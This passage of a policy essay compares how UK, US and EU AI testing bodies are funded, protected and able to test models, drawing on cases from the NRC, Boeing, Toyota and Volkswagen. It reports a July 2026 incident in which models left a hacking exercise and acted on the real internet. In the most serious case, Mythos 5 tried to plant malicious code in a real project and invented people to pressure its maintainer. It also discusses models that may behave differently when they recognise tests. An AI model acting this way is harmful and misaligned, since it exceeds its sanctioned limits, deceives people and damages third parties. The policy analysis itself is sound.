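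A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Supporters also think that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money, ABC News reports. These arguments are serious because a testing body that nobody consults before a model comes out has little influence, however independent it is. AISI's early success owed a great deal to a chair who reported directly to the prime minister.

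But Hogarth had £100 million and freedom to recruit, while CAISI has $10 million and no permanent director. If the move is meant to strengthen CAISI, its next budget should include a large increase. Cairncross also helps run the group that oversees the White House accord with AI companies, so he has a political interest in the accord looking successful. A CAISI report that a signatory's safeguards were weak would embarrass him. He might well pass it on anyway, but the public would have no way of knowing if he didn't.

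The House bill to write CAISI into law would make it more secure. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, and its chairman, Brian Babin, said that he wanted more than the $20 million a year in the text, according to Roll Call. But the bill would only authorise spending up to that amount. Congress would have to supply the money through a separate appropriation, and could provide less than $20 million or nothing.

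The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has worked with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would give CAISI a legal basis and limit many state AI laws. Adding those limits could attract votes from members who want them, but it could also prevent the CAISI measure, which nobody on the committee opposed, from passing, because states have fought hard to keep their own rules.

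### AISI's easier politics

AISI has no statute either, but politicians have treated it much better. A Conservative government created it, and its Labour successors kept it through changes of name and prime minister and the break-up of its department. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the 2025 Spending Review pledged it £240 million, which is equal to four years of funding at the planned £60 million a year. The additional £120 million in October 2026 increases that by half.

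It is still unclear how long the new money has to last, which matters a good deal for staffing. Spread over four years, it would raise AISI's budget to about £90 million a year, enough to create permanent posts with some confidence. Over two years, it would double the budget to £120 million a year and then run out, so AISI would be wiser to spend much of it on computing or short contracts. The same Budget gives £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). This is good evidence of political interest in the subject, though the unit will want to hire some of the same specialists as AISI.

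The contrast with CAISI extends to publication. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office chose to publish the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). A less friendly prime minister could have withheld it. No British government has yet wanted AISI to be quiet, so its record is little evidence of how it would cope with one that did.

### What a founding statute protects

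AISI and CAISI both lack the most obvious protection, a law of their own. The American cases suggest that such a law mostly buys time. Politicians needed very different amounts of effort to change bodies with and without one:

| Body and change | Legal basis | What politicians needed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, closure | Its own statute | A budget that passed both chambers | Nearly 11 months after the 1994 election |
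| US Digital Service, conversion | None of its own | An executive order | The day of the inauguration |
| 18F, closure | None of its own | A decision inside its parent agency | 40 days after the inauguration |
| CAISI, end of public reports | None of its own | An instruction from officials | Less than a month after the June 2026 order |

OTA's opponents had to win votes in public, so its supporters could organise, negotiate and nearly save part of it, whereas 18F's supporters learned of its closure from an email in the middle of the night. An eleven-month closure also gives staff time to finish their work and document their methods. For a body that tests AI, that could preserve much of what a successor would need.

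A statute would do less to protect a body's independence. The National Bureau of Standards had been established by law for half a century when Weeks removed its director over a test result. A law saying only that CAISI exists and evaluates models would not have helped it much in 2026, because CAISI could still have lost two directors and stopped publishing without anyone breaking the law. To prevent that, a statute would have to give the director a fixed term, require written reasons for removing them, and state who may give CAISI instructions about its findings. These clauses are harder to get through Congress than clauses that name and fund the body, because every future administration would find them inconvenient.

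### How far fee funding helps

Under fee funding, the companies a regulator oversees pay for it instead of taxpayers. Having its own income could protect a regulator from a hostile legislature cutting off its money, as happened to OTA, but this depends on who sets the total amount of the fees.

Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010 to collect data on the financial system and warn of the next crisis. Large banks pay for it, and Congress does not vote on its budget. Its director serves a six-year term. By 2017 the office had a little over 200 staff and a budget of about $100 million. The first Trump administration thought it duplicated other agencies' work. The director, Richard Berner, left at the end of that year, before his term ended, and a Treasury official became acting director. In 2018 the administration cut the office's budget by about a quarter and set out to cut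 its staff by more than a third.

The administration could make the cut without a vote in Congress, because the office is part of the Treasury and its director sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury secretary. The law protected the office from hostile legislators but not from a hostile administration. Ordinary congressional funding might have been safer in this case, since Congress would have had to approve the cut.

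The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget, which was over $900 million in 2024, from the owners of reactors and other licence holders. Congress still sets the total every year, and the fees mostly reimburse the Treasury. Cutting the NRC's budget therefore saves taxpayers little, but a politician who dislikes how it regulates can still threaten to do so. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who was in charge of its funding, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it became less burdensome, and it soon overhauled its inspection system. Some of that change was overdue, but the threat worked as well as it would have on an agency funded by taxes.

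Industry fees protect an agency's people even less than they protect its budget. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A month earlier he had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules, speed up its decisions and reduce its staff. Companies kept paying fees to the agency throughout this period.

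New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier AI developers. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the amended Act seems to make AI developers share the new office's costs in the same way. That should protect the office when the state is short of money, but a governor who disliked it could still appoint someone to the department who would keep it small.

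AI companies could easily afford a levy. If five developers split CAISI's $10 million cost, each would pay $2 million, less than OpenAI gave two average employees in shares in 2025. Splitting AISI's planned budget the same way would come to £12 million each. But CAISI and AISI have no power to charge anyone. If they asked for voluntary contributions, a developer that disliked a finding could stop paying as well as withhold its next model from testing.

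Britain is already accepting gifts of this kind elsewhere. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will give its new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million of public money. The conflict of interest is modest because the laboratory will look for biological threats and won't regulate AI companies. The same offer to AISI would be a serious problem. A levy set in law avoids that problem because companies have to pay it regardless of what the testers find.

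### A right to publish

Publishing helped to save Astin. The Bureau's views on battery additives were already public, so Weeks could not dismiss him quietly, and scientists who had never met him could judge whether he was right. Publishing also made enemies for OTA. A testing body is probably safer when it publishes, since a government that shuts it down has to explain why, but it should expect to lose allies over some of its best work.

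A guaranteed right to publish is hard to write for AI because some findings would help attackers, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Others contain companies' secrets, and developers who share models voluntarily could refuse to share the next one if those secrets were published. A workable rule might require the body to publish a short summary within 60 days of every evaluation, leaving out dangerous details. The summary might state only which model the body tested, for which risks, and whether it found anything serious. A minister could delay it only by signing a written reason and sending the full report to a legislative committee with the right clearances. Under such a rule, a named official would have had to defend CAISI's pause for each model.

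The rule would stop a government from suppressing results, but the government could still prevent the tests from being run by moving staff to other work or choosing a director with no interest in the subject. Publishing the list of planned tests each year would make this easier to spot.

### Patrons and customers

Bipartisan support gives a technical body limited protection. OTA's board had equal numbers from each party, and CAISI has had the backing of a unanimous committee vote, a Republican senator, a senior Democrat, OpenAI and a think tank close to the president. This support did not restore CAISI's reports, because the people in charge of CAISI work for the White House, not Congress. Legislators have more influence when they control something the administration wants, such as a budget. Astin's supporters had similar leverage in 1953, when several hundred scientists threatened to leave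 and the government could not easily have replaced them.

CAISI's staff could make the same threat, but it would be weak coming from 20 or 30 people, and the administration might not mind. AISI's staff are in a stronger position because there are more of them and the government plainly wants them. AISI has also given outside researchers more than £15 million in grants, according to its website. That should make some universities keen to defend it, though its most important supporter has always been the prime minister of the day.

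Being needed seems to protect a technical body better than having political allies. The National Bureau of Standards maintained the country's measurement standards and did weapons research for the armed forces, so nobody seriously proposed closing it in 1953. American reactors can't legally run without a licence from the NRC, so even companies that resent it have a reason to keep it going. OTA provided advice that Congress thought it could do without. 18F falls in between, because agencies were using its engineers when it closed but could hire contractors or abandon the projects.

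By this reasoning, CAISI's existence is fairly safe. It has a role in the administration's system for testing models before release, and Reuters reports that its leaders were moved to coordinate that work. But the same role gives an administration more reason to control it. The Digital Service was an extreme case, because the new administration wanted its access to other agencies' systems. A body that becomes essential may survive for decades but lose the freedom to report what it finds.

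### The case for letting governments redirect or close them

There is a respectable argument against all these protections, because they make it harder for elected politicians to get their way. Voters can remove a president or a member of Parliament, but not the director of a testing body. If a party wins an election after promising less regulation of AI, it is reasonable to let it keep that promise. Officials who block it because they know more about the technology would be replacing the voters' judgement about acceptable risk with their own.

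This concern is stronger for AI, because a body staffed by unusually worried people, with guaranteed funding and directors nobody can remove, might exaggerate dangers for years. Ordinary public bodies also outlive their usefulness. AI changes so quickly that a 2023 law fixing what a testing body should study would have missed much of what AI agents were doing by 2026. There can also be decent reasons to close a body. OTA's studies were often slow, and 18F lost money.

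This is a good argument against making a testing body permanent or letting it decide what risks the public should bear, but a weaker one for letting politicians control what it finds. Weeks was entitled to think that the government should leave small businesses alone, and he could have said that people may buy useless battery powder. But he had no special authority on whether the powder worked. Similarly, a president may decide that a model's benefits outweigh the risk that it helps hackers, but Congress and voters can hold the president accountable for that decision only if they can learn that the risk exists.

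Elections don't settle everything about how a body should close, either. Trump's voters in 2024 had no chance to consider whether CAISI should publish its reports, and few of them had heard of it. An open vote in Congress, like the one that ended OTA, gives a closure far more democratic authority than an instruction that the public learns about from unnamed sources.

A law could respect both concerns by letting governments close or redirect the body, but only in public and with some delay. The law might expire after five years, and the body with it, unless the legislature renewed it. Until then, ministers could change the body's priorities by publishing new ones, and could close it early with six months' notice and a vote. The staff would spend those months finishing tests already under way and depositing their methods and results with another agency, where a later government could find them.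 At AISI's planned budget, six months would cost about £30 million, which is a lot to spend on a body the government has decided to close but much less than starting again from nothing.

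## What each way of testing finds and misses

A government testing body is worth funding only if it finds things that companies and their auditors would miss or keep quiet about. AISI and CAISI have published enough results to check whether they do. The better evidence on contractors and delegation comes from cars and aircraft, where regulators have decades of experience and some well-documented failures.

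### What AISI and CAISI have measured

Both bodies spent part of 2026 testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers and which nobody can withdraw after release. The most capable models are closed, so their developers can monitor their use, block dangerous requests and withdraw them if necessary. The time open models take to catch up with today's best closed models is roughly how long hospitals and banks have to prepare before criminals can use the same hacking abilities without safeguards.

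In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One of AISI's two kinds of test consisted of 70 short exercises, some suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security and some for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

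The other test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

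A run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten runs with Opus 4.5 therefore cost about as much as one of AISI's best-paid testers earns in a day. The expensive part is employing people who can build a realistic network and work out why a model got stuck in it.

Government testing can provide a check on a company's own figures. DeepSeek's results implied that its V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on the model in April 2026 and put the gap at about eight months.

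CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its own set-up, and did not accuse the company of inventing anything. The two mainly differed in which tests they used. On a well-known public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. Models often do better on public tests, because the answers may have leaked into their training data or because developers have practised on similar problems.

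CAISI combined the nine benchmarks using a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). CAISI converted ability into points, with every additional 200 points multiplying the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

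CAISI has an interest in the answer too, since the administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. It reduced this problem by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results. AISI's tests of the same model are also some check on it:

| Model | Tester | What it measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | Benchmarks the company chose | About 2 months |
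| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking exercises | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cyber range | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber range | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |

A minister who asked how far behind DeepSeek was could therefore be told anything from two months to eight. Both governments' figures are well above the company's, so the company probably understated its lag. Whether five months or eight is the more relevant figure depends on whether the minister is worried about hacking or about AI in general, and someone on the staff has to know that the lag differs between the two.

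Government testers can also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test network has no defenders watching for intruders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks but doesn't establish one for a well-run bank.

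Within a week, two governments could tell their hospitals what to expect, but neither could delay the release. The testers also had to be selective because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 software flaws.

Results like these go out of date fast. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The new version solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish AISI's other range, in three of ten attempts. A government that had tested only the launch version would have been underestimating the model within weeks.

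### The July 2026 incident

In late July AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare an old cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of those runs a model left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

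AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. Both were common practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve by legitimate means.

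The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July through its general monitoring and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself as it ran.

These mistakes show what skills safe testing requires. Someone has to check that each task has a legitimate solution and control what the test machines can reach. The hardest part is probably predicting what a new model might do that the last one didn't, since a safe set-up may become unsafe within months. A body that hires excellent hackers also needs people to secure its own laboratory, or its tests could cause the damage they were meant to prevent.

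Contractors can make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses AISI's incident alongside several in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents, all in that partner's tests.

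AISI handled the aftermath well. It asked METR for an independent review and published its account a week after the alert, whereas the Australian government took far longer to hear about the Medicare breach. But AISI was also lucky that the model had used an anonymity network, which is the sort of traffic security teams look for. A model with less conspicuous traffic might have continued for longer before anyone noticed.

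The incident also suggests what a test this size can catch. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *N* runs all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, so AISI could hardly have missed it. If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs, all 122 runs would miss it 29% of the time. If it misbehaved in 0.1% of runs, they would miss it 89% of the time, and the government would probably hear that the model was well behaved.

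Companies can look for much rarer behaviour than government tests can. When Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. Behaviour found in one of every 100,000 of those transcripts would appear about 92 times. No government test comes close to that scale, which is a strong argument for letting officials examine company records as well as models.

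### What each level of access shows

The lowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. This is enough to prove that a safeguard fails, because the tester only has to get past it once. It is much less useful for finding out what the model can do, because refusals interfere with the tests. Testers don't need anyone's permission to use it. A company could close one researcher's account, but it can't easily keep out every researcher without also losing customers.

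Testing a model without its safeguards measures its underlying ability. AISI and CAISI tested the American models this way when they compared them with Kimi K3. Otherwise, the American models' refusals to hack would have made them look less capable relative to Kimi. Testers should have both versions. If a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks without safeguards and 5 with them, the released version looks fairly safe, but the government knows that this depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and that a criminal who found a way round them could use the model for the other 55 tasks.

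Internal records show how the model behaved when nobody had arranged a test. They include logs of training and staff use, and the company's own assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but that control should depend more on watching models in use. AISI's testers would probably have missed that behaviour too if they had had the model for only a few days.

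Records can also show what a company knew and when, which testing can't. But they contain only what the company chose to log, and they give little evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. An official with access to the records but not the model could check the company's account but couldn't test its safeguards.

With closed models, testers normally need the developer's cooperation for anything beyond the public interface. AISI tells potential recruits that it has "priority access to top models", but the interruptions of 2026 showed how easily that access can stop. The EU had less access to begin with. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that by May 2026 the AI Office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, while OpenAI was offering its own new model. The offer was helpful, but it also made OpenAI look better than its rival.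 A regulator that tests only what companies offer will learn most about the companies that want to be tested.

Open models don't have this problem. AISI got round DeepSeek's occasional refusals just by asking again, and anyone with enough computing power can do the same. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing such models alongside American and European ones. Government testers need nobody's permission to examine open models and don't risk losing future access by criticising them. This may help explain why so much of the detailed published work covers Chinese open models, even though the most capable models are not open.

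### Asking for records and posting inspectors

The AI Office no longer has to rely on what developers offer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, notes that its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", were somewhat complex. Makers of the most capable models got extra questions. He also reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, a post that Transformer had found unfilled in autumn 2025.

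According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said the requests didn't go to every developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

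Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connects the requests with the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the same report, the Office had first looked at documents the two companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient. This was useful work for a small staff within weeks of getting its powers, and it required people who could read the documents and notice what was missing.

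The answers will still be the companies' own descriptions of themselves. A developer could truthfully say that outside evaluators get "extensive access" when they get only two weeks with the public interface. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing. Each company would have to say what it decided at each point and why. That would make the answers easier to compare, though it wouldn't reveal decisions that nobody thought to list.

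In October 2026, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies' work while a model was still in development. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the experts would assess risks and could slow or stop work on a model they judged too dangerous. The Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argues that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. Gardhouse and colleagues give a more technical reason for this kind of approach, which is that regulators who check only occasionally are poorly equipped to oversee AI agents that keep acting between checks.

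America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, has posted resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Each plant has at least two, with offices on site. They can enter almost any part of the plant unannounced, sit in on meetings and read the staff's reports of faults. The NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too friendly with the people they watch. They normally report a serious problem to the NRC instead of ordering a shutdown themselves.

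Inspectors stationed at a reactor can still miss what is wrong with it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had been on site for years as the damage developed, and signs of the leak were visible, but they did not grasp how serious it was. The NRC had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection by several weeks.

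Hungary's idea would take 16 people, plus some holiday cover, if each of eight developers had two inspectors. An inspector who read the logs of Anthropic's tests every week might well have found the first false visa application in May, which could have prevented the other 19. But the inspectors would have to recognize an unusual log. Otherwise, the EU would be paying for inspectors who miss warning signs, as inspectors did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

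The legal and political obstacles look more serious than the staffing problem. Most frontier developers are in California, where EU inspectors have no right to an office. Inspectors would also learn the plans of several competing companies, any of which might later offer them a job. Hungary would go further than the NRC if it let on-site inspectors stop a project themselves. It would be easier to defend a system in which inspectors raise the alarm and officials in Brussels, who don't work alongside the engineers, decide what to do.

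### Toyota's throttles and NASA

In August 2009 a Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Many drivers suspected the electronics instead.

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was poorly placed to find out. Congressional investigators said NHTSA officials had told them the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The transport secretary disputed this, but nobody thought the agency could analyse the software in a modern engine on its own. In March 2010 the government asked NASA for help.

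NASA's engineers reviewed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, examined cars whose owners had complained, and exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation to see whether the throttle would open. After ten months and about $1.5 million, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous accelerations, but added that this did not prove that no such fault existed.

This is close to the best case for borrowed expertise. NASA was not trying to sell anything to Toyota or NHTSA, its engineers were used to software that must not fail, and it had access to the code. NHTSA could have ordered a recall if NASA had found a fault.

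The dispute continued in 2013, when a software expert, Michael Barr, told an Oklahoma court that he had found serious defects in Toyota's code after studying it for much longer than NASA had. He also said that NASA had worked from wrong information about how the system protected its memory. The jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash. The verdict doesn't prove that software caused the crash, and a committee of the National Academies had already judged NHTSA's decision to close its investigation reasonable. Still, the agency had few staff who could tell the public which experts to believe. The committee recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of outside specialists and review what expertise it needed on its own staff.

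A year later Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case, and admitted that it had misled customers about the floor mats and sticking pedals. NASA could not have exposed this, because the government had asked it to examine the electronics. Contractors tend to answer only what the contract asks, so a government that hires them still has to know what to ask.

The AI Office is buying help before an emergency. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth €9.08 million in total. Five cover different risks: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, broader risks to society, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The contractors are supposed to work out how each kind of harm could happen and build evaluations for it, and the Office decides what to do with the results.

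Having contracts in place matters more for AI than it did in the Toyota case. NHTSA could wait ten months for NASA because the cars did not change in the meantime. If AISI's estimate of the gap between frontier and downloadable models is right, a ten-month investigation of a frontier model would probably finish after criminals could download one just as capable.

### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

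Delegation gives the checking to people who know the product well and are there from the start. On the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually delegated to Boeing employees nearly nine in ten of the plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

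In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to judge it properly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important safety documents still gave the lower figure, so some of the FAA's specialists were assessing a much weaker system than the one in the aircraft.

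A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who replied said they had felt undue pressure in their work.

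Delegation found the problem six years before the first crash, far earlier than any government laboratory could have, but the knowledge never reached anyone free to act on it. The employees formally represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and their managers had a schedule to keep.

The inquiries also show that a regulator can have the right expert advice and still not use it, so they don't support a simple conclusion that government experts would have prevented the crashes. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

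The FAA could still take work back. In November 2019 it announced that its own inspectors, instead of Boeing's staff, would approve each new MAX before delivery, and it began to return part of that job only in 2025. A 2020 law also required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and introduced penalties for interfering with them. None of this would have been possible if the agency had delegated so much that nobody on its staff could inspect an aircraft.

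The internal teams that AI companies promised under the White House accord will be in a similar position to Boeing's employees, but with less protection. They will know the models well and may find problems early. But no regulator appoints them, the law doesn't require them to report to one, and CAISI doesn't have the staff to take over if they fail.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen deceived regulators for years by programming its diesel cars to run differently during emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a standard pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions and switched the pollution controls fully on, then turned them down on the road. American regulators had been approving the cars since the 2009 model year, based mostly on such tests.

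Outsiders were the first to notice that Volkswagen's diesel cars broke emissions limits on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid a small team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on Californian roads. The university's part of the work cost less than $100,000. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another at 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it with measuring equipment in the back.

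California's air regulator had lent its laboratory to the project, and the same two Volkswagens passed the standard test there. The university's team now knew something was odd but not why, and it couldn't make Volkswagen explain. It published its results in May 2014.

The regulator's engineers spent more than a year investigating. Volkswagen offered various technical explanations and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update, but the engineers tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. They then designed new tests that departed from the standard pattern, which made the cars behave more as they did on the road. By the summer of 2015, Volkswagen had no explanations left. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear they would not approve the next year's models, and on 3 September Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

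The university could not have forced that confession, but California might never have looked into the cars without the university's work. The state's laboratory had tested diesel cars by the approved method for years without suspecting anything. California added the patience and skill to keep rejecting bad explanations, and the power to keep cars off the market. AISI has something like California's laboratory, while the AI Office has something like its power to block sales.

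AI models may behave differently under test without anyone programming them to. AISI still can't say when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional exercise. If models can recognise tests, a good result may only show how they behave when they think someone is checking. The nearest equivalent to a road test is examining records of ordinary use, which only the company has. Testers can also vary their exercises, as the Californian engineers did, and make them more like real work. The most realistic way to do that is to connect the model to the real internet, but then it may act in the real world, as AISI found in July.

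Outside researchers with ordinary accounts might be the first to notice that a model behaves differently with customers than with evaluators, much as the university found that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in official tests. These researchers are numerous and inexpensive, and AI companies don't choose them. But someone in government would still have to take their findings seriously, repeat the work with better access and confront the company.

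The table below compares the three approaches using evidence from these cases. It counts the university's team as outside testers, although no government was paying the team.

| | In-house testing | Contractors and other outside testers | Delegation to company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | One week for Kimi K3; more than a year to get the truth from Volkswagen | Ten months for NASA; probably faster with a contract already in place | Fastest at finding problems, as with MCAS in 2012, but the news may never reach the regulator |
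| **Depth** | Good on finished models; poor on rare behaviour without company records | Can be very good, but limited by the contract and by what the company reveals | Potentially the deepest, since staff see the whole of development |
| **Independence** | Free of company money, but exposed to ministers and often reliant on company-granted access | Good when government pays; poor when the company chooses and pays, as in Gujarat | Weakest; 39% of Boeing's representatives who replied had felt undue pressure |
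| **Cost to government** | £60 million a year planned for AISI | $1.5 million for NASA's study; €9.08 million for the AI Office's contracts | Low, but someone still has to supervise: about 45 FAA staff for Boeing |
| **Ability to act** | None at AISI or CAISI; strong where the tester's agency can refuse approval, as in California | None of their own; they have to persuade a regulator | The company can stop at once, but may choose not to |
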